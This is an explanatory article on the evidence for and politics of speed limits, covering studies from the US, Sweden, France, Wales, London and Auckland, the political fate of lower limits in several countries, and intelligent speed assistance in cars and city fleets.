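Thirty-eight American states raised the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph in 1987, the year Congress first allowed it, and two more followed in 1988. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, cites two studies that found 15 and 19 percent more deaths on these roads, and a third that found 22 percent more fatal crashes. All three increases are well below van Benthem's estimate for three western states.

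Not everyone accepted these findings. Chang, Carter and Chen concluded in 1991 that the increase disappeared after a year, once drivers had got used to the new limit. Lave and Elias argued in 1994 that the higher limit had saved lives, because police could leave the interstates and patrol more dangerous roads. They found that the risk of death on all roads combined had fallen by 3 to 5 percent. Lund and Rauch had already objected to this kind of comparison because rural interstates account for so few of all road deaths that an increase there could go unnoticed in the total.

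After Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, states went on raising their limits for two decades, which gave researchers a longer record. Farmer, who worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, modelled the death rate per mile in each state from 1993 to 2017:

ln(death rate) = α + β₁ × year + β₂ × limit + other factors

The speed limit variable is the highest limit posted anywhere in the state, in steps of 5 mph. The model also includes the change in unemployment, the share of young people and the use of seat belts. On interstates and freeways, each extra 5 mph raised the death rate by 8.5 percent (β₂ = 0.0813, and e^0.0813 = 1.085), with confidence limits of 5.5 and 11.5 percent. An extra 10 mph gives an increase of 18 percent, which is close to what the studies of the 1987 change found.

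On other roads, each 5 mph increase in the maximum limit was associated with 2.8 percent more deaths per mile traveled (0.9 to 4.7 percent). Farmer estimated that 36,760 fewer people would have died over the 25 years if maximum limits had stayed at their 1993 levels. For 2017 alone, the estimate was 1,934 fewer deaths, or about 5 percent of all road deaths that year.

About 23,000 of those deaths were on other roads, where the state's maximum limit usually doesn't apply. Many states raised some of their lower limits in the same period, and people used to 75 mph may drive faster after they leave the freeway. The model can't separate these effects from other differences between states, so the estimate for these roads is less certain than the estimate of 13,638 extra deaths on interstates and freeways.

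That figure has weaknesses too. The model has no separate baseline for each state, so the figure may partly reflect that sparsely populated western states tend to have both high limits and high death rates. Farmer also had no consistent data on road improvements or safety campaigns, and only three states kept a 65 mph maximum throughout, which left few states for comparison. Still, Friedman, Hedeker and Richter reached a similar total. They attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to higher limits, and Farmer's model gives about 15,700 for the same years.

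Farmer calculated that driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves 6.6 minutes over 100 miles. Traffic typically speeds up by only 1 or 2 mph when the limit is raised by that much, so the average driver saves between one and three minutes.

Sweden raised the limit on some motorways from 110 to 120 km/h as part of a national review in 2008 and 2009. Anna Vadeby and Åsa Forsman of VTI, the Swedish road research institute, found about 15 more serious injuries a year on these motorways, but no significant change in deaths. Swedish motorways have few deaths, so even a sizeable increase would be hard to detect.

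### After limits went down on rural roads

In the same review, Sweden lowered many more limits than it raised. It aimed to match each road's limit to how well the road protects people in a crash, so limits on undivided roads often went from 90 to 80 km/h. Vadeby and Forsman found that deaths on those roads fell by 14 a year, or 41 percent, while serious injuries did not change significantly.

A fall of 41 percent is surprisingly large for a drop in traffic speed of only about 3 km/h. Under the Power Model, with an exponent of 5.5, a slowdown of that size would prevent roughly 18 percent of deaths. Chance or other safety improvements may account for some of the rest, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

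France made a similar cut all at once on 1 July 2018, lowering the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on about 400,000 km of two-way roads without a central barrier. Cerema, the public agency that evaluated the change, estimated in 2020 that more than 300 fewer people had died over the first 20 months compared with the 2013 to 2017 average. Deaths on these roads fell by about 12 percent relative to the rest of the network, and the average journey took about one second longer per kilometre.

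The 12 percent figure is more useful, since a comparison with earlier years alone would count any general improvement in safety as an effect of the new limit. The French figures may also understate the limit's potential effect. From November 2018, during the "yellow vest" protests, vandals disabled a large share of the country's speed cameras, so drivers had less reason to slow down.

These results fit the wider literature. In most of the studies that Grembek and colleagues reviewed, lowering a limit by 5 mph cut deaths by 10 to 30 percent, and on roads with limited access it cut injuries by 8 to 15 percent. In rural Montana, however, a 5 mph reduction seemed to reduce injuries but reductions of 10 to 15 mph seemed to increase them. Other places that lowered limits by large amounts still saw fewer injuries.

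### After limits went down in towns

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the limit on about 12,000 km of streets from 30 to 20 mph. Collisions on 20 mph roads were bound to rise because there were now far more of these roads. OSR, Britain's statistics regulator, therefore considers it more reasonable to compare total collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads before and after the change.

On that basis, the Welsh Government recorded 1,469 injury collisions in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the 1,886 in 2022, the last full year under the old default. If collisions happen independently, chance variation alone gives a range of about 17 to 27 percent for that fall. The 2025 figure was slightly higher than the 1,445 collisions of 2024, so the improvement came early and then levelled off.

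Collisions on these roads had already been declining for a decade, so comparing them with other roads and countries matters more than the raw fall. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) made that comparison for the Welsh Parliament, using four-quarter averages from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024.

| | Collisions, 20 and 30 mph roads | Collisions, other roads | Casualties, 20 and 30 mph roads | Casualties, other roads |
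|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% | −23.8% | +4.4% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% | −5.2% | −3.1% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% | +3.1% | −6.4% |

Collisions on the Welsh streets fell by about 19 percent relative to similar streets in England and 24 percent relative to those in Scotland. Many English and Scottish councils were also introducing 20 mph limits, so these comparisons would understate the effect in Wales.

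The most recent figures appear to show a larger fall. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, published on 29 October 2026, reports that collisions fell by 37 percent and casualties by 35 percent between April to June 2023 and the same months of 2026. Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, gives the underlying counts, with collisions falling from 477 to 299 and casualties from 584 to 378.

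Much of the latest drop probably has another cause. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, casualties fell by 20 percent both on 20 and 30 mph roads and on Welsh roads as a whole, which a limit introduced in 2023 is unlikely to explain. Lee Waters, the former minister who introduced the policy, told Browning that casualties had not fallen on the Welsh roads that kept their limits. This was true up to the end of 2024 but not in the latest quarter, when casualties on all roads were 25 percent below their 2023 level. If the two groups of roads started with about the same number of casualties, the number on the other roads fell by about 15 percent. Relative to those roads, casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by about 24 percent, much the same as in 2024.

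Casualties fell by the largest number among drivers and passengers, although the policy's main aims concern pedestrians and cyclists. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports about 400 fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025) states that it is too early to judge the effect on pedestrians and cyclists alone, because a reliable comparison needs at least three years of data both before and after the change.

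The effect on the most serious injuries is also less certain. In May 2023, one Welsh police force adopted a classification system that records more injuries as serious. After adjusting for this, Senedd Research found that the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 17 percent on 20 and 30 mph roads and rose by 7 percent on other roads. Deaths on all Welsh roads went from 96 in 2022 to 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, but these numbers are too small to show much about the policy's effect.

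Journeys took slightly longer. Transport for Wales timed 15 routes in both directions, morning and evening. Of the 60 average times, 57 increased, 44 of them by two minutes or less. Journey times became more predictable in 45 of the 60 cases. At the speeds measured on through roads, the new limit adds about 17 seconds per mile. Early air monitoring in the trial areas found no material difference in nitrogen dioxide.

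London's 20 mph zones had a larger effect, but they also had speed humps and other measures that physically slowed traffic. Chris Grundy and colleagues, whose result Orsi and colleagues cite, studied casualties in London from 1986 to 2006 and found a 41.9 percent reduction in the zones after allowing for the general trend. That reduction reflects the lower limit and the redesigned streets together, whereas Milan lowered the limit without changing the streets and saw little effect.

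### Why casualties fall by more than speeds

In Wales, mean speed on the through roads fell by 3.3 mph, or about 12 percent. For a drop of that size, the Power Model with an exponent of 3.9 predicts 38 percent fewer injury crashes, and the exponential model predicts 27 percent fewer. The measured reduction was smaller, at roughly a fifth to a quarter. One likely reason is that the speed monitors stood on through roads, while many residential streets already had slower traffic, so speeds there had less room to fall. Researchers would therefore expect a modest change in speed to produce a marked fall in casualties.

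Grembek and colleagues suggest another reason, that the fastest drivers slow down most. The Milan comparison fits this, because the 85th-percentile speed differed by more than 3 km/h between the two groups of streets and the average by only 2.3. The Welsh data do not fit it, because the 85th-percentile speed fell by 2.8 mph, slightly less than the mean. The share of vehicles at 35 mph or above did drop from 10.4 to 3.9 percent by early 2025, but this could happen even if the fastest drivers slowed no more than everyone else.

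### Other explanations for the results

**Regression to the mean** can make a useless measure look effective. Suppose a town has 100 identical streets that each average two crashes a year. By chance, about 14 of them will have four or more crashes in a given year, with an average of 4.5. If the town lowers the limit on those 14, they will probably average about two crashes the next year, a fall of more than half, even if no driver slows down.

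Regression to the mean is the greatest problem where an authority picks roads for their bad safety record. Auckland lowered limits on many of its high-risk roads in June 2020, and Auckland Transport reported about 30 percent fewer deaths on them over the next two years, while deaths rose on the rest of the network. Comparing them with other roads accounts for general trends but not for regression to the mean, and a single city has few enough deaths that chance can greatly affect the result. New Zealand raised many of its lowered limits again in 2025. Under the three-year standard that Transport for Wales uses, the effect on casualties can't be established before 2028.

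Wales and France are much less exposed to this problem because both changed the limit on a whole class of road, regardless of each road's crash record.

**Enforcement** often changes along with the limit. If police step up patrols when new signs appear, a before-and-after study counts the effect of the patrols as an effect of the new limit. Grembek and colleagues consider this hard to correct for because police practice varies so much between places. For an authority deciding whether to lower a limit, the combined effect may be the relevant one, as long as it can afford to keep the patrols going. Welsh speeds have drifted upward since the first winter, which is a reason to doubt that early results will last without the patrols.

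**The pandemic** reduced traffic in 2020 and 2021, so those years are a poor baseline. The main Welsh comparisons start later, in 2022 or 2023. The French evaluation ended just before the first lockdown, and Belfast's three years of follow-up had also ended by then. Auckland's two years were atypical because they included a lockdown of more than three months in 2021.

**Diverted traffic** is harder to rule out. If drivers avoid the slower streets, crashes may move to other roads. Wales has no official figures for traffic by speed limit, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile driven on its 20 mph roads. Collisions on its other roads rose by roughly 8 percent between 2022 and 2025, which could reflect diversion, although total traffic also grew by 2 percent.

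The 20 and 30 mph roads had 417 fewer collisions in 2025 than in 2022, while the other roads had about 120 more. Even if diversion caused all of that increase, it would cancel less than a third of the improvement. In London, Grundy and colleagues found that casualties fell by about 8 percent on the streets next to the 20 mph zones, so the zones do not seem to have moved the danger to those streets.

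## Why limits rarely fall and sometimes go back up

Lower limits have mostly reduced casualties and have usually lengthened journeys by a minute or two. Even so, few governments have lowered the limit on a whole class of road, and several that did later reversed part of the cut.

### Delays that everyone feels, deaths that nobody can name

Suppose a lower limit delays each of a town's 100,000 drivers by one minute a day and prevents one death a year. Every driver can notice the delay, but nobody can tell whose death the limit prevented. In the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 15 July, the MP Scott Arthur regretted this and said that being able to show which lives a limit had saved "would change everything".

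Road deaths attract little attention because they happen one or two at a time. McAndrews (2010), in *Road Safety in the Context of Urban Development in Sweden and California*, cites a United Nations report that classed crashes as "small disasters", which strike a family, whereas an earthquake strikes a whole community. McAndrews argues that crashes together amount to a large disaster that never ends. Many people also blame crashes on bad drivers, so they see less reason to change the limit for everyone else.

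Small delays, by contrast, can add up to a very large total. A Conservative member of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, said the Welsh Government itself had estimated that the 20 mph default would cost the economy about £8 billion. Phil Jones, a transport consultant who chaired the Welsh taskforce on 20 mph, told the committee that economists multiply a delay of about two minutes by millions of journeys, 60 years and a standard value of time. In the invented town, a delay of one minute a day adds up to about 608,000 hours a year, or £6 million at £10 an hour, although each driver loses only about six hours.

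Jones dismissed the £8 billion as "not real money", because nobody can do much with two minutes. But if small delays don't count, it is hard to explain why a tiny reduction in each pedestrian's risk should count. A better objection is that the figure counts the delays but leaves out the crashes prevented.

The same person can also want a low limit on one road and a higher one on another. Nicholas Lyes of IAM RoadSmart, a driver-training charity, said in the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 3 June that people are very supportive of 20 mph outside their own house but less keen on it where they drive. Many residents who support a 20 mph limit on their own street may therefore oppose one on every street.

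### Divided authority

A city that wants a lower limit may lack the power to set it. New York City could not post 20 mph on most ordinary streets until the state legislature passed Sammy's Law in 2024, named after a 12-year-old boy whom a driver killed in 2013. Birmingham, in England, asked the British government for the power to make 20 mph, instead of 30, the default limit on its streets with street lights. Jones thought this unworkable because drivers crossing into neighbouring Sandwell would meet a different default with no sign marking the change.

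Lower limits are easier to introduce and to cancel when local politicians decide them. Jones told the Transport Committee about a former councillor in Felixstowe who had a 20 mph limit ready to introduce, but he lost his seat and his successor scrapped it. Jones would still leave the choice to councils, since no ministry can know the right limit for every street. But he would make any politician who sets a limit above national guidance sign a statement estimating the extra casualties.

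France lowered the national speed limit on rural roads to 80 km/h, but after the "yellow vest" protests, a 2019 law let the heads of the *départements* restore 90 km/h on roads they manage. Dozens have done so on at least part of their network.

### Planners who must provide both speed and safety

In *The politics of speed*, Svensson, Summerton and Hrelja (2013) studied how officials in the Swedish county of Östergötland made decisions about speed limits. They interviewed 28 politicians, planners and engineers and found two informal alliances. One wanted fast roads so that people in small towns could commute to jobs in the cities. It included leading municipal politicians, regional planners, and the national road administration's traffic engineers. The other wanted lower limits to prevent deaths, and consisted mainly of municipal traffic planners and the road administration's safety engineers.

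Organisations were divided internally, and engineers in the same regional office could be on opposite sides. Planners in the mobility alliance called the roads the region's "bloodstream" and treated 45 to 50 minutes as the longest commute most people would accept. One politician complained that nobody seemed to care if "Vision Zero leads to zero employment". A safety engineer said that talking about lower limits was almost taboo.

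The mobility alliance had more power. Safety engineers could get a measure approved when it improved both safety and traffic flow, such as a barrier down the middle of a road, but they usually lost when safety required slower traffic. Between 2005 and 2008, residents made 87 formal requests for lower limits on particular roads. The county refused 79 and granted the other eight only in part.

The county may still have been right, since some requests may have concerned roads that were already fairly safe. One county also doesn't represent all of Sweden. The national review of 2008 and 2009 lowered many rural limits, so a national programme could achieve reductions that individual residents could not.

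McAndrews interviewed road professionals in Sweden and California and found that they had similar ideas about safety and faced the same conflict between faster traffic and fewer injuries. The main difference was the institutions around them. From the mid-twentieth century, Swedish architects, planners and engineers designed suburbs for public transport, walking and cycling as well as cars. In the United States, agencies that had developed around the car often resisted such designs. The Federal Highway Administration's annual budget at the time included more than $9 billion for safety and $23 billion for reducing congestion.

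In 2002, California had 11.7 road deaths per 100,000 people and Sweden had 5.8. Both had 7.9 deaths per billion kilometres driven, although the Californian distance covers all vehicles and the Swedish distance covers only cars. Much of the difference in deaths per person is therefore due to Californians driving farther. Lower limits are also harder to pass in California for this reason, because people who drive farther lose more time when limits fall.

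### Limits that most drivers already break

English guidance discourages councils from using signs alone to set a 20 mph limit where the average speed is above 24 mph. Campaigners call this "Catch-24". According to Jones, some council officers tell elected members who want a 20 mph limit that the guidance rules it out. The guidance has a rationale, since signs alone slow traffic only slightly, but it means streets with faster traffic need costly physical changes before they can have the lower limit.

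Brian Gregory of the Alliance of British Drivers makes the opposing case in Autocar's *MPs weigh 20mph limit for England as motoring groups hit back*. He argues that a limit set at the median speed "criminalises 50%" of drivers, including the statistically safest, and that only "heavy, overbearing enforcement" would make them obey. Jones replied to similar arguments in the committee by asking whether people would rather be hit at 29 mph in a 30 zone or at 25 mph in a 20 zone, where the driver is breaking the law but is less dangerous. Jones's answer addresses the injuries but not Gregory's complaint about turning ordinary drivers into offenders.

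Enforcing speed limits also creates opposition. Ruth Cadbury, who chairs the committee, said that where the limit keeps changing along one road, people see it as "just a money spinner" for the authorities. Lilli Matson of Transport for London replied that no money from speeding fines goes to local authorities. London's police used to issue between 150,000 and 200,000 prosecution notices a year and now issue more than 800,000, so many more Londoners have a personal reason to resent a limit. In France, vandals angry at speed cameras disabled many of them.

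### The cost of signs and road changes

Like Brake, Jamie Hassall of the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road safety charity, objects to the cost of signing 20 mph limits street by street. He told the Transport Committee that councils put signs in rural hedges, which then grow over them. He would instead lower the default limit and sign only the exceptions. By his figures, about 80 percent of roads are minor, yet the national limit is 60 mph. With a lower default, only the other 20 percent would need signs.

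Changing the default limit still costs money. The island of Ynys Môn (Anglesey) replaced nearly 700 signs when Wales changed to 20 mph. Once a council has paid for new signs, however, the cost of replacing them again discourages a return to the higher limit.

Rebuilding a street costs far more than putting up new speed limit signs, but some changes to the road are cheap. Jones suggested narrowing traffic lanes, whose standard British width of 3.65 metres is simply 12 feet converted to metric. He also suggested leaving out the centre line after resurfacing, which he said lowers speeds by 1 or 2 mph.

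### Wales

The 20 mph default began as a fairly popular promise. Davies (2026), in *20mph and all that*, recalls campaigning for it as a Labour politician in the 2021 election, when speeding cars frightened residents of his area. Jones's taskforce had advised ministers to hold a "national conversation" about residential streets before changing the law. The ministers did not, partly because of the pandemic and a lack of money, and only began to engage with the public after making the decision.

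More than 400,000 people signed a petition against the policy, in a country of about three million. The government kept the default but revised its guidance in 2024 to make it easier for councils to restore 30 mph on selected roads. Jones told the Transport Committee that most of the 22 councils have changed only five or ten roads each, and some have changed none. Wrexham has restored about 50. It had initially exempted only about 2 percent of its network, compared with 10 percent in Blaenau Gwent, so some of its reversals were probably on roads it should have exempted from the start.

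Labour lost the Senedd election in May 2026, and Davies notes that commentators often blame the speed limit. That autumn Reform UK, an opposition party, proposed a motion calling on the new Plaid Cymru government to scrap the 20mph default. Members rejected it by 51 votes to 37 (Bro Radio, *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*).

Reform's Jason O'Connell pointed to the 91 deaths on Welsh roads in 2025. Labour's Vikki Howells objected that this total includes roads with every speed limit, and the transport minister, Mark Hooper, said that 19 of the deaths were on 20 mph roads. Reform also complained about waste. After replacing its signs, Ynys Môn approved 22 of 25 proposals to restore 30 mph.

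A Conservative member supported the motion, while Plaid Cymru, Labour and Green members spoke against it. The default stayed in place after the party that introduced it was defeated, because the next government also wanted it.

### New Zealand

New Zealand's lower limits had no such protection. Under a Labour-led government, councils and the national transport agency reduced limits on many streets and some highways from 2020. The National Party won the 2023 election after campaigning against "blanket" reductions. Its transport minister then made a rule requiring authorities to reverse many of the cuts by July 2025. A minister can make such a rule without a new Act of Parliament, so a change of government was enough to raise the limits.

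Authorities can still lower individual limits after consulting the public and publishing the expected costs and benefits. In July 2026 the transport agency proposed changes on six short stretches of highway in Otago and Southland because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Proposed changes target speed limits* (2026). The newspaper's *Speed limits to be lowered on seven Canterbury state highways* describes cuts that the agency went ahead with farther north, and its *Speed limit drops on the way despite opposition* reports that limits in the Selwyn district, near Christchurch, were also due to fall despite local objections.

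The government that reversed the general reductions has allowed lower limits on particular roads with a safety problem. This approach avoids the objection to blanket limits, but each lower limit needs its own justification, and progress is slow.

### Switzerland

Swiss cities including Lausanne, Zurich and Winterthur have set 30 km/h limits on parts of main roads, mainly to reduce noise. Centre-right parties in the federal parliament have generally wanted to keep 50 km/h on such roads. At parliament's request, the federal government announced new conditions for 30 km/h limits in August 2026 (Le News, *Federal government sets new rules on 30km/h zones*, 2026).

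From 1 October, a municipality that wants a 30 km/h limit on a main road must obtain an expert assessment showing that the limit is unlikely to divert traffic onto residential streets. The government had also proposed requiring municipalities to consider quieter road surfaces first. Most cantons, cities and municipalities strongly opposed this proposal, partly because such surfaces are expensive, and the government dropped it.

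Since 2023, municipalities have been able to lower limits on residential streets to improve residents' quality of life, without the expert assessment required on main roads. This rule is a compromise between a parliament that wanted traffic to keep moving on main roads and local authorities that refused to pay for new road surfaces. The assessment has a reasonable purpose, because diverted traffic could move danger and noise to quieter streets. But it also mildly favors higher limits, because it adds a step to lowering a main-road limit but not to leaving it at 50.

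### England

England has not decided whether to follow Wales in adopting a 20 mph default. The British government's road safety strategy of January 2026 aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65 percent by 2035, but its main commitment on speed is to update the guidance for councils. The Transport Committee opened an inquiry into the strategy and asked in several sessions whether England should have a 20 mph default. Its *Road Safety Strategy* page lists hearings up to 18 November, and the committee had not published a report by early December.

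All four witnesses at the July hearing on speed favoured 20 mph. Cadbury said the committee had invited the Road Haulage Association, which represents lorry, coach and van operators, but that the association had pulled out. Declan Pang of the association told Autocar that his name had been on the witness list but that nobody had invited him.

Jones would like a national 20 mph default but thinks it may be "too much of a political ask". He said Scottish ministers had considered one but "took fright politically" and instead made 20 mph the normal policy, to be introduced town by town. Steve Cole of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told the Transport Committee that MPs worry about losing their seats or appearing on the front page of the *Daily Mail*. England may end up with something like the Scottish approach without a new law. Adrian Berendt of the campaign group 20's Plenty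 for Us said 68 of England's 154 local authorities were already committed to 20 mph.

### Whether opposition fades

Berendt's main evidence that people get used to lower limits is a second Welsh petition. It attracted 2,378 signatures, two years after an identical one attracted more than 400,000, but some people may not have signed it because the first had failed to end the policy. Davies, who supports the limit, wrote in November 2026 that it "remains widely disliked". Berendt and Davies could both be right if people still dislike the limit but no longer feel strongly enough to protest.

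Support may also depend on how early residents are involved. During the pandemic, Kent introduced 20 mph limits in Faversham and Tonbridge. Berendt said that opposition was about equally strong in both towns, but Faversham also had a great deal of vocal support because organisers had involved residents earlier. He said that residents of both towns have since accepted the limit.

Polls give a mixed picture:

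- Representative research in Kent, cited by Berendt, found 60 to 80 percent support for 20 mph across the county's districts.
- An online poll by the Swiss broadcaster RTS found 51 percent in favour of more 30 km/h zones and 46 percent against.
- In Startline Motor Finance's *Three quarters back UK-wide 20mph speed limit* (2026), 72 percent of motorists supported 20 mph in urban areas.

The Startline figure is doubtful because the company may have counted some supporters twice. The figure equals the 39 percent who were happy to drive at 20 mph plus the 33 percent who thought the limit made roads safer for cyclists and pedestrians. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the published answers add up to well over 100 percent.

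None of these polls measured opinion both before and after a limit changed. A proper test would involve asking a representative sample the same question before a new limit and again several years later, then comparing the results with those from a similar place where the limit stayed the same. Election results are a poor substitute. Labour's defeat in Wales had many possible causes, and Matson gave no figures to support the claim that some London politicians gained support after slowing traffic.

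### The case against lower limits, and the replies

People in small towns often have no practical alternative to driving, so a lower limit could put some jobs out of reach. In 45 minutes, a commuter can travel 67.5 km at a steady 90 km/h but only 60 km at 80 km/h, which shrinks the area within reach by about a fifth. This would most harm people who can't afford to move closer to work. Lyes also warned that a lower limit on rural roads could encourage risky overtaking, and would prefer cuts only where the crash data support them.

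The actual loss of time is likely to be much smaller. When Sweden lowered rural limits from 90 to 80 km/h, average speed fell by only about 3 km/h. If a commuter slowed from 90 to 87 km/h, the area they could reach in the same time would shrink by about 7 percent. Jones considers 60 mph far too high for undivided rural roads, because people are unlikely to survive a head-on crash at that speed. But a commuter who obeys the limit exactly would still lose the full amount of time.

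**Doubtful compliance.** Pang argues that drivers lose confidence in 20 mph limits when authorities apply them to major roads without regard to the setting. Widespread disobedience could then weaken respect for limits where they matter most. But the more drivers ignore a limit, the less time they lose overall, so opponents contradict themselves if they claim both that nobody will slow down and that the whole country will lose hours. They can still argue that the lost time is shared unfairly, because careful drivers slow down while others carry on as before. Evidence from Wales partly answers the doubts about compliance, since a modest fall in speed there was enough for a marked fall in collisions.

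Police can't watch every street, so traffic law depends on most people accepting it. On this view, a government that lowers a limit first and explains later damages that acceptance, even if its casualty forecasts are right. Jones, who considers the Welsh policy a great success, largely agrees with this criticism of how it was introduced, and said England should learn from Wales "how not to do it".

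Supporters reply that Labour had put the policy in its manifesto and won the election. They add that the consent of people other than drivers matters too. A child walking to school, for example, bears part of the risk of fast traffic but has no vote. Paul Rock, a Green member of the Senedd, described the disagreement as a question of "whose freedom do we value".

A trial could let people judge a new limit from experience before a council makes it permanent. Kent used an experimental traffic order in Faversham, monitored the results and then kept the limit. It also used one in Tonbridge, where it returned small parts of one or two roads to 30 mph. Some traffic engineers believe the law does not allow experimental orders for speed limits, and Jones wants Parliament to settle the question. Arthur also saw a political risk, because a campaign against a trial can keep growing while its opponents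 still hope to stop it.

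## Speed control built into ordinary cars

New speed limit signs alone slow traffic only slightly. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) could get more drivers to comply without speed humps or patrols. An ISA system works out the local limit and, when the car exceeds it, warns the driver, pushes back against the accelerator pedal or cuts engine power. The European Union has required ISA in every new car sold there since July 2024, but the driver can override it or switch it off.

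### How the car finds the limit

Some cars read speed limit signs with a camera, some use satellite positioning to look up the limit on a digital map, and some do both. A camera can't read a sign covered by a hedge. Default limits are harder for a camera to detect than posted ones because a street may have no speed limit sign. A map can be out of date, and positioning errors can place the car on the wrong road where a fast road runs beside a slow one.

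The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the EU's technical rules, which require a standard of accuracy but let manufacturers choose the equipment. A system must recognise a clearly visible sign within two seconds of passing it. In a road test, it must also find the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance, and for at least 80 percent on each of three types of road. The test covers 250 miles, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The manufacturer must maintain this accuracy for 14 years and supply free map updates for the first seven.

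The system does not have to account for weather or time of day when determining a national default limit. For example, the French motorway limit falls from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a car can still show 130.

If the camera and the map disagree, the system should follow the sign on the road. A draft of the regulation with changes proposed by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, stated that real signs should take precedence over any other information. The final technical requirements don't specify how manufacturers should combine the two sources, but the result is judged against the signs. If the system can't find a limit, it must tell the driver, and it must put a question mark beside any limit it has assumed.

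### From a warning to a power cut

Manufacturers can choose a flashing light followed by a sound, a flashing light followed by vibration or resistance in the pedal, pedal resistance alone, or control of the engine's power.

The warnings are brief. If a driver holds a steady 60 km/h where the limit is 50, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds and a sound starts after four. The sound must stop within five seconds so that it doesn't annoy the driver too much. The car need not warn again until its speed drops below the limit, the driver lifts off the accelerator and presses it again, or the limit falls. A driver who tolerates the sound for a few seconds can therefore continue at 60 without hearing it again.

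A car with speed control starts to reduce power within 1.5 seconds and settles at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. The driver can override this by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch off either kind of system, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

| System | Follows the local limit? | Can the driver exceed it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ISA | Yes | Yes, by ignoring the warning | EU cars with a light and sound |
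| Active ISA, pedal override | Yes | Yes, by pressing harder | EU cars with speed control |
| Active ISA, timed override | Yes, plus a margin | For 15 seconds at a time | New York City's own vehicles |
| ISA without an override | Yes | No | Swedish proposal for 2030 cars |
| Fixed limiter | No | Not above its one set speed | EU lorries, at 90 km/h |

A fixed limiter is much cruder than ISA. A limiter set at 65 mph does not stop a driver from going 65 on a 25 mph street, as Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues point out in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024).

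### The law in late 2026

The EU required ISA on new models from July 2022 and on every new car from July 2024. The Commission has promised to evaluate its vehicle safety rules, including this one, in 2027. The ETSC wants the rules revised quickly, arguing that industry pressure weakened some of the technical standards (ETSC, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission proposed a ten-year freeze on new safety requirements for small electric cars. These cars would still need ISA, but stricter ISA rules adopted during the freeze might not apply to them.

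The rules also don't cover cars already on the road. ETSC (2026) warned in a briefing for Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council that Europeans are replacing their vehicles less often, which delays the benefit.

Britain did not adopt the 2024 requirement, although some trade reports describe ISA as mandatory there too. The RAC expected manufacturers to fit it anyway, because leaving it out of British cars would add to production costs (*Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*). Auto Express reported in July 2026 that the RAC had since called for all new models sold in Britain to have ISA that intervenes instead of only warning the driver.

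The United States has no federal requirement for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new cars. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended one in 2023, after a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph and caused a crash that killed nine people. The board would accept a system that only warns the driver. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required warnings in new cars from 2030, but it did not become law. Safety ratings may have some influence instead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) proposes checking whether ISA turns on every time the car starts and how it responds when the car is 5, 10 or 15 mph over the limit.

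American lawmakers have gone further with repeat offenders. The District of Columbia passed the first law in February 2024, requiring active ISA in the vehicles of drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving. Several states passed similar laws in 2025, according to Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*. The details differ:

- Virginia judges can order a limiter for a driver caught at 100 mph, as Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* (2026) reported in July.
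- Illinois requires one after two qualifying offences within 12 months. Neveau (2026), in *New Illinois law will require speeders to install limiters in vehicles*, describes it as an alternative to suspending the driver's licence. Drivers pay for it themselves, with exceptions for people on low incomes.
- New York's measure had become law by early December, according to *New York advocates and lawmakers honored for work on speed-limiter law* (2026). An earlier bill covered drivers with six speeding tickets in a year or 11 licence points in 18 months.
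- Michigan lawmakers are preparing a bill that would also count violations recorded by cameras (Daily Press' *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026)).

These laws could prevent some extreme speeding, but they cover too few drivers to change the speed of ordinary traffic much.

Lorries have had fixed limiters for far longer. EU law caps goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes at 90 km/h. The Commission has proposed exempting electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes, because the weight of their batteries can push them over the 3.5-tonne threshold. ETSC objects that a heavier van is more dangerous to other people whatever powers it. American regulators announced a plan in 2022 to require limiters on large trucks, but withdrew it in 2025.

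### Trials in fleets and with volunteers

New York City has fitted active ISA to about 500 of its own vehicles, including cars, trucks and school buses. The device stops the driver from accelerating beyond a set margin over the mapped limit. For most of the trial that margin was 11 mph, the same as for the city's speed cameras. The device does not brake, so a vehicle can still go faster downhill. Drivers can press a button to suspend it for 15 seconds, but they can't switch it off.

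Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones without ISA, using records from the 60 days before and after activation. They counted only the time when a vehicle was going no slower than 5 mph below the limit, since a driver stuck in traffic cannot speed. The share of this time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17 to 1.14 percent in the vehicles with ISA and rose from 3.13 to 3.43 percent in the others. Allowing for that rise, ISA cut severe speeding by about two-thirds.

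However, the device enforced only a cap of 11 mph over the limit, and drivers spent just as much time as before speeding within that margin. In a separate group of 130 vehicles with a record of speeding, severe speeding fell by about half in the first month, but milder speeding increased slightly.

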